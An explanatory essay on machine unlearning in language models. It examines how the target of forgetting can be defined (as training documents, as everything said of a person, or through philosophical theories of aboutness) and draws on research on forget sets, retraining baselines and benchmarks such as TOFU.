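# What Counts as Knowledge About a Target When Specifying What an AI Should Forget

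## What it means to make a model forget, and why the target needs defining

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained AI model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. With data filtering, developers instead leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Interest in unlearning began with privacy law. In 2014 Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain and had outdated reports of his financial troubles delisted from its search results. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) describes his victory as pivotal for the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists uses beyond privacy from later research, including the removal of copyrighted novels, artistic styles, toxic language and knowledge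 that might help someone build a weapon.

Whoever makes such a request names a target, which is the person, topic, field or ability that the model is meant to forget. Deciding which of the things the model knows belong to the target is much harder than naming it, and no method can start until someone has done so, if only by default. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, asks whether a model meant to unlearn Joe Biden must also lose the colour of his cat.

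### Why there is no row to delete

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then computes an error, called the loss, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it would be about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Nobody enters the fact that Paris is the capital, but after trillions of words the accumulated adjustments make the model likely to complete the sentence with "Paris". The same parameters also affect its predictions in countless other sentences.

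A database stores each record in its own place, so someone can find it and delete it. Aslam and colleagues explain that neural networks have no such units and instead hold information as statistical patterns spread across their parameters. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by a large group of specialists in machine learning, law and policy, concludes that nobody can cleanly pick out one piece of information in the parameters and remove it. The text that a fact came from is often just as scattered. Liu points out that the fact that Biden is the US president appears in news articles, books and casual messages, in many different wordings.

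### Filtering and unlearning

Bogen and colleagues note that one can search a training set like a database, even though the model itself is not one. Data filtering relies on this. Stability AI trained version 1.5 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a vast, largely uncurated collection of web images that included a lot of explicit material. For version 2.0, Aslam and colleagues recount, the company filtered the data more strictly and trained again from scratch, and the new model was less able to produce explicit images.

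Filtering training data can do little more than make it harder for a model to produce the target, because the model generalises from whatever data remains. A model that never saw a particular phone number may still generate it, having learned what phone numbers look like. Concepts are even harder to filter out. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who wants a model without Spiderman. Removing every copyrighted image of him that can be found would still leave images of people wearing Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted removed.

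Retraining a large model is also very expensive, so most research concerns the second route, in which engineers start from the finished model and adjust its parameters. They prepare two collections. The forget set holds examples of what should go, and the retain set holds examples of what the model is meant to keep. Most methods of this type, according to the survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, then seek a low value of one combined quantity, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives in its barest, two-term form. With the simplest removal term, which researchers call gradient ascent, the objective is

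$$\min_{\theta}\;\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\,[\ell(x;\theta)]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\,[\ell(x;\theta)]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, F for the forget set, R for the retain set, ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on an example x, and 𝔼 for the average over a set. Because of the minus sign, the first term falls as the loss on the forget set rises, so the procedure pushes the model to get those examples wrong. The second term falls as the loss on the retain set falls, which helps preserve the model's performance on that set. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

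Ordinary training lowers the loss, but this procedure raises it on the forget set. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the text approaches zero, so engineers stop the run early, replace the first term with a gentler one, or add a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. The model may still be damaged. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows a model that had unlearned an invented geology author with one of the gentler methods. Its answer to a question about the author's name was that the name was not mentioned, followed by the stray word "sierpina".

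The formula works for any F and R, so if F contains recipes, the model loses recipes. It also leaves open whether the model should lose only the influence of the listed examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, or everything of the kind they exemplify. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) attributes the erratic behaviour of earlier methods to this lack of specification, and requires a target that separates what is in scope from what is out of it. Yet its own prompt for generating suitable refusals has a slot for the name of the unlearning task and forbids any content "within" that task, so the language model that reads the prompt still has to decide what the task covers.

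### Three senses of knowing

The claim that a model "no longer has" some knowledge is also ambiguous. In the plainest sense, a model has a piece of information if it outputs it when asked. In a second sense, it has the information if someone can get the model to output it, perhaps by rewording the question, supplying surrounding text or letting the model reason at length before it answers. In a third sense, it has the information if a researcher can read it from the model's internal states (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), even if the model never outputs it.

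Models often encode facts that they cannot readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which gave the usual answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, flagship models of 2025, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training, so the encoding rate for facts about a private person may well be lower.

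Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the third sense in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three small open models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. Their measure of knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. By that measure, the classifier scores showed on average 40 per cent more knowledge than scores based on the model's output probabilities. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. The questions covered only four relations, such as spouse and author, and the gap ranged from 14 per cent for one model to 57 per cent for another, so the average is a weak basis for generalising.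 The gap is still a problem for unlearning, because a test that only asks a model questions can miss knowledge that remains inside it, and anyone can look inside a model once its developer has published the parameters.

Aslam and colleagues draw on the ethics and epistemology of forgetting to consider which sense should matter to the person who wants something forgotten. They count a system as knowing X if it has encoded X so that it can reproduce X or act on it under suitable conditions, whether or not it has beliefs. They distinguish three grades of forgetting. In the first, the system never learned X or has become exactly like one that never did. In the second, it learned X and lost it imperfectly, which is the usual result of adjusting parameters. In the third, it still holds X but filters keep X from coming out, which they regard as suppression rather than true forgetting. Suppression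 can fail when someone finds a way round the filters, but their deeper objection is that the system still holds X, which would be true even if the filters were perfect. Similarly, citizens may object to a state having detailed records of their whereabouts even if it were certain never to use them.

Their case for strong forgetting rests on the principle that ought implies can. Nobody can fairly demand that a friend exactly forget an embarrassing episode, because human memory does not allow it. The demand has force for a developer, who can retrain a model from scratch, as Stability AI did to exclude explicit images. One objection is that retraining is expensive. I think a more fundamental objection is that a developer can retrain without X only if somebody can say what material X includes.

 

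Aslam and colleagues invent a man called Dorian. A model repeats false accusations of fraud against him from a few forum posts, but also correctly describes him as an entrepreneur and a gardener. A developer can find those posts, but may not be able to find the material behind a model's knowledge of an artist's style or a branch of virology. In those cases, the ethical argument first needs a definition of the target, which the three grades of forgetting do not supply.

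### A person, a topic, a hazardous field

Actual requests vary widely in how fully anyone could list what they cover. Some concern a person. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT output containing the claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison. The story was false, but Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that it included his full name and details that resembled his real life. Ireland's regulator now has the case.

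Others concern a topic or a body of work. Artists demanded that Stability AI remove their works from the training data for Stable Diffusion, which could closely imitate their styles. Aslam and colleagues note that the company left the works in when it retrained the model for version 2.0, and later offered artists a way to opt out of version 3.0. Although an artist's works can in principle be listed, there is no way to list a style or everything to do with Harry Potter, the target of a well-known experiment in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, the aim was to stop a model from generating Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles.

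Requests to make a model forget a hazardous field tend to come from researchers and developers rather than an injured party. In 2024, a group of researchers made such a request with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer-security risks. They presented it together with unlearning as a way to reduce malicious use. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) uses biosecurity as its example of a domain that nobody can list in full, and contrasts it with clinical records, which can be listed. Knowledge about a person falls between the two, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers usually turn a request about a person or other entity into a list anyway, by gathering samples "related to" it. The difficulty is deciding which samples count as related.

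### What a sentence is about

Philosophers use the term subject matter for what a sentence is about, as distinct from whether it is true. "The kitchen tap drips" and "The kitchen tap does not drip" contradict each other but have the same subject matter. The distinction matters for removal because the murder story is about the Norwegian man even though it is false.

One subject includes another if everything that belongs to the second also belongs to the first, as the subject of the house includes the subject of the kitchen. Two subjects overlap if they share a smaller subject. The house and the street's plumbing overlap in the house's pipes, though neither includes the other. A sentence is entirely about a subject if that subject includes all of the sentence's subject matter, and partly about a subject if the two overlap. "The kitchen tap drips" is entirely about the kitchen, and therefore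 entirely about the house. "The kitchen is larger than the bedroom" is only partly about each room, but it is entirely about the house.

Suppose someone wants a model to forget the kitchen. If the developer removes only what is entirely about the kitchen, the model keeps the comparison with the bedroom and still knows something about the kitchen's size. Removing everything even partly about the kitchen would also remove some knowledge of the bedroom, which nobody asked the model to forget.

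### The Flores and Ross family

Facts about people are often of this mixed kind. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a test set of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birth years and jobs. They invented the people because the real knowledge bases they tried were full of gaps, and because it is hard to check whether a model has learned a given real fact. Researchers can train a model on the invented facts and then see which ones remain after unlearning. In the paper's opening example, the target fact is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband.

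The target fact is as much about Wyatt as it is about Camila. The marriage is about both Camila and Xavier. The sentence identifying Wyatt's father does not mention Camila, and few people would say it is about her. Wyatt and Xavier may also have their own reasons to want the model to keep it. Yet anyone who knows both this fact and the marriage can work out the target fact.

An engineer who has to fill a forget set and a retain set must take a position on this. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) observes that the retain set in effect defines the forget set. An engineer who puts the identity of Wyatt's father in the retain set has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that it does not count as knowledge about Camila. Five views of the target offer a principled way to make that decision. They define a target as a set of training documents, everything said of a named person or thing,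 a question that the model should be unable to answer, certain parts of what sentences say, or an ability to cause harm. We can test each view by asking which of the three facts it marks for removal and which it leaves in place.

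## The target as a set of training documents

The classical view in machine learning treats the target as a list of documents. On this view, a model has forgotten the documents when it matches one that never trained on them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the strictest form of this view and would reserve the word "unlearning" for it.

Yoon and colleagues begin their case with how much an ordinary request leaves undecided. "Forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. If the target is the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. They treat these as policy questions for whoever runs the application. A list of documents avoids such questions because each document is either on the list or not, so an engineer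 can apply it without judging what the documents are about.

The list also gives a standard of success, because someone can in principle train a second model without the documents and compare it with the model that was made to forget them. Test scores are hard to interpret without that comparison. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers to questions about the removed material, and a model that refuses every question will score lower while resembling the retrained model less. TOFU, a widely used test set about invented authors, includes a retrained model for this reason. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a missing answer as success.

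Their best example is a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without the right to use them, and must then undo this. Blocking the model's answers to those problems would leave any general ability it had learned from the solutions. On the document view, the model may keep that ability only if a model retrained without the solutions would also have it. A theory that defines the target by subject matter would struggle to reach this conclusion, because skill at algebra is not about the solutions. The document view also fits complaints about consent. Bogen and colleagues, who are sceptical of unlearning in general, accept that if someone objects only to the unauthorised use of their data, it may not matter that a model can still infer things about them from properly obtained data.

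### What retraining would have produced

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each retraining run gives a slightly different model. A definition therefore has to compare two probability distributions over models. Let D be the training set, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. In the standard definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues set out, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D, every F and every set S of possible models,

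$$\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in S]+\delta$$

The definition requires the edited model to have any given property with about the same probability as a retrained model. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ adds a small allowance. Suppose the property is answering a certain question correctly, and half of all retrained models have it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the edited model must answer correctly with a probability between about 0.44 and 0.56. An unlearning procedure whose models never or always gave the right answer would fail the definition.

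So a model can satisfy the definition and still answer correctly about the forgotten material. It only has to lose what it knew because of F, and it may keep whatever it would have learned elsewhere. For a single example, the memorization score, which Feldman introduced in 2020, measures the difference:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,D,i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

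Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is its answer in the training data, and f is a model drawn at random from those that training could produce. The score is the probability that f gives that answer when example i is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a picture of a cat labelled "chair". If 95 per cent of models trained with the picture called it a chair, and 1 per cent of models trained without it did so, the score would be 0.94. A correctly labelled picture of an ordinary cat would score close to zero, because models can learn to label it correctly from other pictures of cats.

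A companion score, cross-influence, measures how much one example affects the model's answers on another. When memorization and cross-influence are both low for everything in the forget set, the correct procedure is to leave the model unchanged. When memorization is high and cross-influence is low, unlearning removes the listed examples and little else. When both are high, the model also gets worse at things outside the forget set. The document view probably works well for Dorian, the invented man whom a few forum posts falsely accuse of fraud, since without those posts a model would have no source for the accusation. It works badly for a fact that appears on hundreds of pages, because removing any one page changes almost nothing.

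Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether language models could still complete passages after being retrained without them. They trained models from scratch, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that shared shorter runs of words with the passages, the retrained model completed only about 1 per cent.

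The 40 per cent figure probably overstates what would happen with private facts. *Train Once, Answer All*, which repeated the design with another model, reports that the text such models complete verbatim is especially often software licences and other boilerplate. Boilerplate circulates in many slightly different copies.

 

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gives the copyright notice at the top of a program file as an example. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to discount. They built training sets that contained no long run of words from a chosen passage, only shorter fragments and other disguised material, and models trained on these sets still completed the passage. A search for documents containing the passage would have found none of this material, even though whoever wrote it was working from the passage.

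### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different tasks. Untraining removes the influence of the examples in the forget set F, and its reference is a model retrained without F. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. Its reference is a model retrained without F_full, the set of all training examples of that concept or behaviour. They illustrate the difference with a model that recognises shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the circles but fails on the star, because the remaining data contains many circles and few stars. After unlearning, it fails on all circles and stars. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "unlearning" for the task that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining.

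The two tasks are the same when the list is complete. When it is incomplete, Triantafillou and colleagues admit in a remark on their definition, the forget set "doesn't uniquely specify" the behaviour. This admission undermines the claim that a list makes a theory of aboutness unnecessary. Suppose a forget set holds two sentences, one saying that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross and the other that her husband is Xavier Ross. They could be a sample of facts about Camila, or of facts about who is related to whom. Only under the second reading should the model also forget who Wyatt's father is. Adding more sentences helps only if whoever picks them already has one reading in mind, so anyone assembling F_full must already know which examples belong to the concept.

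Algorithms do not reliably identify the target either, because they can remove less or more than the intended concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which engineers had found only some of the corrupted training examples, and methods designed for untraining failed badly at removing the rest of the corruption. They also cite the opposite result, in which a model made to unlearn the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. They doubt that any natural F_full exists for some abilities, such as detecting edges in images.

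Every image used to train an image classifier has a label, so engineers can remove a whole class at a time. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* challenges the assumption that the label and the target concept coincide. Someone might want a model to forget poodles when its only relevant label is "dog", or to forget pets when it has separate labels for dogs and cats. The paper studies mismatches in the target, the model and the data, and proposes a method that raises the loss on the forget set while training further on selected remaining examples. Such a method can remove a target that differs from the labels, but someone still has to define that target.

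### Choosing the documents

People who ask for removal can rarely see the training data. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, therefore let them submit examples instead. Someone might send photographs of herself that were never in the training data, and these form an unwanted set, D_u. The organisation that runs the model adds a wanted set, D_w, on which its answers should stay the same. The task is then to find the forget set that solves

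$$\max_{F\subseteq D}\;\sigma(M_D,\,M_{D\setminus F},\,D_w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M_{D\setminus F}(u)-M_D(u)|\ge T\;\;\text{for all }u\in D_u$$

M_D is the original model and M_{D∖F} is the retrained one. σ measures how similar their answers are on the wanted set, and T is the smallest change that counts as forgetting. For a classifier, any change of predicted class is enough. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for solving every case, and solves an easier substitute.

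In this formulation, the documents serve to specify the target, which is whatever D_u and D_w jointly pick out. A training photograph of the requester can stay if it doesn't affect the model's answers, unless she submitted that photograph. A stranger's photograph may have to be removed. Neither result makes sense if the target is simply her documents.

The relevant training documents are hard to identify even for a song, whose words anyone can look up. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with CleanSlate, a benchmark built from 4,616 American chart songs and 50 books. The aim is to stop a model from reciting a chosen work while it keeps its factual knowledge of that work and its ability to recite others. They found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The lyrics also appear in a Python file, a newspaper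 report on a flash mob and a food review, in a passage about a sandwich. Some of a song's text can also come from documents older than the song. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of its text matched a corpus that predates it. The food review may help a model recite the song it quotes, though it is not about that song, while an article that discusses the song without quoting it contains knowledge the model should keep.

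The researchers then tried to make six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forget 50 works each. They gave a model 100 characters of a work and counted the next 100 as extractable if the model assigned them a probability of at least one in a thousand. They used three search methods to assemble forget sets from training corpora. Unlearning these sets with an algorithm called SimNPO reduced the number of extractable passages by about 21 per cent in the requested works and by 23 to 26 per cent in the other works. Using the test passages themselves as the forget set raised these reductions to 99 and 86 per cent and lowered scores on six general tests by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

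The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of documents. On three of the models, using the forget sets from one search method, SimNPO removed 10.5 per cent of the requested passages and UNDIAL removed 98.2 per cent. UNDIAL also removed 83.5 per cent of the passages from other works.

None of these algorithms retrains the model, so the results do not refute the definition based on retraining. They do show that a reasonable list can serve the requester badly. Jha and colleagues suspect that other works were damaged because they share text with the listed ones. Another possibility is that the algorithms weakened recitation in general. When UNDIAL was given the test passages, it suppressed 84 per cent of the passages from other works but barely changed the average on the general tests. One would expect this if UNDIAL had treated the forget set as a sample of recited text rather than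 as the 50 particular works the requester meant.

When a request is about a person, the requester also cannot see what the model has learned about them, so the request may not match it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this mismatch forget-set misalignment. They took 20 invented authors from TOFU and wrote the request to cover only some of what the model knew about them. For each author, they used three groups of five questions. The model had learned the answers to the first two groups, but the request covered only the first. The model had never learned the answers to the third group, which one version of the request also included. The researchers then applied 60 steps of gradient ascent to the forget set. The table gives the probability of the correct answer before and after.

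| Facts | Before | Request covers only learned facts | Request adds facts never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the facts left out of the request only slightly more than facts about unrelated people, so forgetting some facts about an author did not spread to the rest. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved the intended forgetting but did much more damage to its knowledge of other authors. These results come from small groups of questions and a crude algorithm, though the researchers found the same pattern in larger forget sets.

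Their remedy is to prompt the model for facts about the person, break its answers into single facts, ask follow-up questions, and discard claims that it does not repeat consistently. Even then, the model had not been trained on 54 per cent of the facts in the resulting forget set, compared with 91 per cent when another language model recalled facts about the person. The remedy also no longer defines the target by documents. Kim and colleagues count a fact as memorized if the model reliably produces it, whichever document it came from, and they include stable falsehoods because a user would still see them.

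### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues base their sceptical case on a distinction between removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters, while suppression makes chosen content less likely to appear in its outputs. Because suppression leaves the data's influence in place, it would probably not satisfy a law that demanded deletion. Neither removal nor filtering guarantees suppression. They add that a model's outputs depend on what users tell it, and that people can use harmless outputs for harmful ends.

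The Spiderman example from Bogen and colleagues, in which every list of images is either too narrow or too broad, also counts against using retraining as a reference. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard". But before anyone can retrain a model without Spiderman, someone must decide whether photographs of Halloween costumes count, and every comparison with the retrained model depends on that decision. The same problem arises with people. A request to delete a woman's photographs might cover only pictures of her alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures in which she is walking past in the background. Deletion laws usually avoid the question by referring to something definite, such as the data tied to a user account, but training sets are rarely organised that way.

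The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, so its training data excluded unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The data did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a figure that plainly resembles him. Bogen and colleagues treat this as an example of what the gold standard would deliver. Removing the photographs as well might have helped, but it would have meant discarding licensed pictures, and preventing every close resemblance might require removing other cartoon mice too. Suppression is awkward in a different way, because a filter that blocks Spiderman has to be able to recognise him.

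Defenders of the document view can accept all of this. By the standard of Yoon and colleagues, CommonCanvas did not fail, because nobody had listed the holiday photographs, so the model was free to learn from them. If Disney wants no Mickey at all, it wants control over outputs, which they regard as a different problem. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which reports exact deletion from language models with billions of parameters, also says that exact deletion and goals for a model's behaviour "answer different questions".

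This reply preserves the definition, but many actual requests fall outside it. The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as a murderer complained about a story that probably appeared in no training document, so there would be nothing to list. Privacy law does not always require removal either. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to suppress certain search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The document view works best for complaints about the use of particular records, such as those involving a breached licence or withdrawn consent. When someone objects to a model's knowledge or output, the list can at most be a means of addressing the objection.

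### The verdict on the Flores and Ross family

Applying the document view to the Flores and Ross family requires knowing where the model learned each fact. Suppose the three facts come from three separate documents, and Camila's request lists only the one that names Wyatt as her child. The documents about her marriage and Wyatt's father then stay in the training set. A retrained model might still name Wyatt as her child because it learned this elsewhere or combined the two remaining facts, and the definition permits both.

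All three facts could instead come from a single family newsletter. If the request lists the newsletter, the model loses its source for all three, including the identity of Wyatt's father, and for any unrelated content, such as recipes. Camila has asked for the same thing in both cases, but what the model forgets depends on how someone divided the family's news into documents.

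## The target as everything said of a named person or thing

Camila's request names a person, so everything the model knows about her, from any source, is a more natural target than a list of documents. To apply this view, we need a rule for deciding which sentences are about Camila. The simplest rule is that a sentence is about the objects it describes. "John helped Jack" describes John and Jack, so its subject matter is the set of those two men. Hawke (2017), in *Theories of Aboutness*, calls this the subject-predicate conception and tests it against ordinary judgements of whether a remark is on topic.

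### Perry's situations

The philosopher John Perry made the rule precise in 1989, using what he called situations. A situation is a limited part of the world that determines whether some objects have certain properties or stand in certain relations, and leaves everything else open. A situation that contains only Jane might determine that she is a lawyer, but it would determine nothing about John.

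A situation verifies a sentence if what it settles is enough to make the sentence true. To verify "A and B" it must verify both parts, and to verify "A or B" it need verify only one. It verifies "not A" if it settles that A is false. An object then belongs to the subject matter S of a sentence φ if it is part of every situation that verifies φ:

$$S(\varphi)=\{x : x \text{ is part of every situation that verifies } \varphi\}$$

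Every situation that makes "Jane is a lawyer and John is an accountant" true contains both Jane and John. Some of these situations also contain Jane's office or John's sister, but others do not, so the sentence's subject matter is just {Jane, John}. The sentence is therefore partly about Jane. If Jane and John both live in Maine, it is also entirely about the residents of Maine, because that set includes them both. "Jane is not a lawyer" has the same subject matter as "Jane is a lawyer", because any situation that makes either one true must contain Jane.

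The rule fails for some sentences containing "or". Suppose a model has learned from forum posts that Dorian is a thief or Jane is a thief. A situation containing only Dorian can verify that sentence, and so can a situation containing only Jane. The two situations have no object in common, so the sentence's subject matter is empty. Hawke points out that this leaves Perry's defenders with a dilemma. If they say that the sentence is about nothing, Dorian's request does not cover it. If they say that it is about everything, because the empty set is a subset of every set, it falls under every request. Contradictions cause a similar problem. No situation verifies "Dorian is a thief and Dorian is not a thief", so it is trivially true that every object is part of every situation that does, and the rule counts the sentence as being about everything.

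One repair is to break a sentence into its simplest clauses and pool the objects found in each, regardless of how the clauses are joined. The sentence about the thieves is then about both Dorian and Jane, as it should be. Hawke discusses several theories that pool subject matters in this way, although they build subject matters from something richer than objects.

Pooling does not distinguish "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". Both headlines involve the same two objects, so a theory that identifies subject matter with a set of objects has to give them the same subject matter. Yet sentences about the same objects can differ in whether they are on topic. Hawke notes that in a conversation about Jane's children, "Jane is the mother of Beth" is relevant and "Beth is the mother of Jane" is not. The same problem arises with properties. If the topic is Jane's profession, "Jane is a lawyer" is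 relevant and "Jane is a serial procrastinator" is not, though on this theory both have the subject matter {Jane}.

This failure does little harm when someone wants a model to forget everything about her, since all of these sentences would be removed anyway. It matters when the request is narrower. For example, Camila might want a model to forget who her children are but still know about her published work. She could specify that request with a question such as "Who are Camila's children?", but not with a set of objects.

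### Maine and New England

Nelson Goodman found a different problem in 1961. "Maine experiences cold winters" seems to be about New England, because Maine is part of New England. "New England experiences cold winters" also seems to be about Maine. These examples suggest two general principles, that a sentence about a part is also about the whole and that a sentence about a whole is also about its parts. Maine is part of the world, so by the first principle the sentence about Maine's winters is about the world. Hawaii is part of the world too, so by the second principle the sentence is also about Hawaii. By the same reasoning, any sentence about one place would be about every other place, which is absurd.

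Hawke keeps the first principle and rejects the second. A remark about the speed limit on the highway is about the law, and copyright is part of the law, but the remark has nothing to do with copyright. Goodman's own solution was that the sentence about Maine is about New England only relative to certain other sentences. But every sentence is about New England relative to some sentence, so this notion cannot be used to limit a request.

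A family raises the same puzzle. "Xavier Ross has diabetes" is about a member of the Flores and Ross family and so, by the first principle, about the family. If, by the second principle, everything about the family were also about each member, Camila's request would cover the medical history of her husband and every cousin. Rejecting the second principle prevents this, but some claims about a family are also about its members. "Everyone in the family committed fraud" is an accusation against Camila even though it doesn't name her, while "The family is the largest in the village" gives no information about her in particular. A better test would be whether a claim applies to each member or only to the group. Similarly, "The bank dismissed its whole compliance team" is about Camila if she belonged to the team, but someone who doesn't know whether she did cannot tell.

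The first principle can also expand a target too far. If the bank were the target and its employees counted as parts of it, a model would have to forget everything it knew about anyone who worked there. Perry's theory avoids this, but in its basic form it also excludes too much. It does not count the sentence about Maine's winters as being about New England, because {Maine} is not a subset of {New England}. Hawke suggests that a supporter could fix this by adding an object's essential parts to its subject matter. That would include Maine, if New England could not exist without it, and exclude the bank's employees, since a bank survives when any one of them leaves.

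### Building a list of facts about a person

Entity unlearning is the researchers' term for removing everything a model knows about a person or thing. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) define the target as all the model's knowledge related to the entity, but concede that nobody can list this knowledge in advance in a realistic case. Researchers therefore build the forget set in various ways.

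TOFU, a test set from 2024, avoids the problem by using invented authors. It has 200 of them, each with 20 question–answer pairs that are a model's only source on that author. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, which in effect determine what counts as being about someone. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the profile of one invented author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The profile includes his birthplace, his books and a literary prize, but also his parents' jobs, florist and game developer, which are as much about his parents as about him.

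RWKU, also from 2024, uses 200 famous real people and supplies no training text about them. Some of its test items are sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a fact blanked out. *Opt-Out* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia for the forget set as well. It takes 20 of the most viewed people and has GPT-4o turn each paragraph of their pages into as many question–answer pairs as it can. It builds the retain set the same way, from the pages of ten neighbours per person, whose pages link to the target's page and are linked from it. This produced about 647 pairs per page. Here, a fact is about a person if it appears on that person's page, so a marriage mentioned on both spouses' pages could end up in both sets.

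Most people who might want a model to forget them have no Wikipedia page. MAGE, a method Li and colleagues published in April 2026, starts from a name or a short description and gets everything else from the model. The program prompts the model ten times for short statements about the person and extracts the items those statements mention, such as other people, works and dates. An item that appears in three of the ten answers scores 0.3. The program keeps items that score above a threshold, queries the model about how each relates to the person, and repeats this for two or three steps. It then turns linked items into questions whose answer is the person's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" It also builds questions about neighbouring people from chains of items that avoid the target, and the unlearning algorithm uses these to identify what to preserve.

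Ma and colleagues measured how much an incomplete list matters. They prompted a model to write questions about a TOFU author, kept only those containing the author's name, had the model answer them, and discarded any answer the model did not confirm in all five checks. They then compared the resulting list with the author's 20 real question-answer pairs, using a score that rises with the similarity of the closest matches and reaches 1 when the list is complete.

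| Pairs in the gathered list | Coverage of the real facts | Average rounds of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17.4 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 35.8 |

Doubling the list from 20 pairs to 40 raised coverage by only 0.11 and took more than five times as much prompting. Longer lists also damaged the model's general abilities more under most algorithms.

Coverage had a large effect on forgetting. Ma and colleagues applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, to a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the result with a model that had not been trained on data about the author. They measured success by the p-value of a statistical test, where a high value indicates little evidence of a difference between the two models. The p-value was 0.53 when NPO used the 20 real pairs and 0.09 when it used 20 gathered ones. The average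 probability of the correct answers was 0.03 with the real pairs and 0.51 with the gathered ones.

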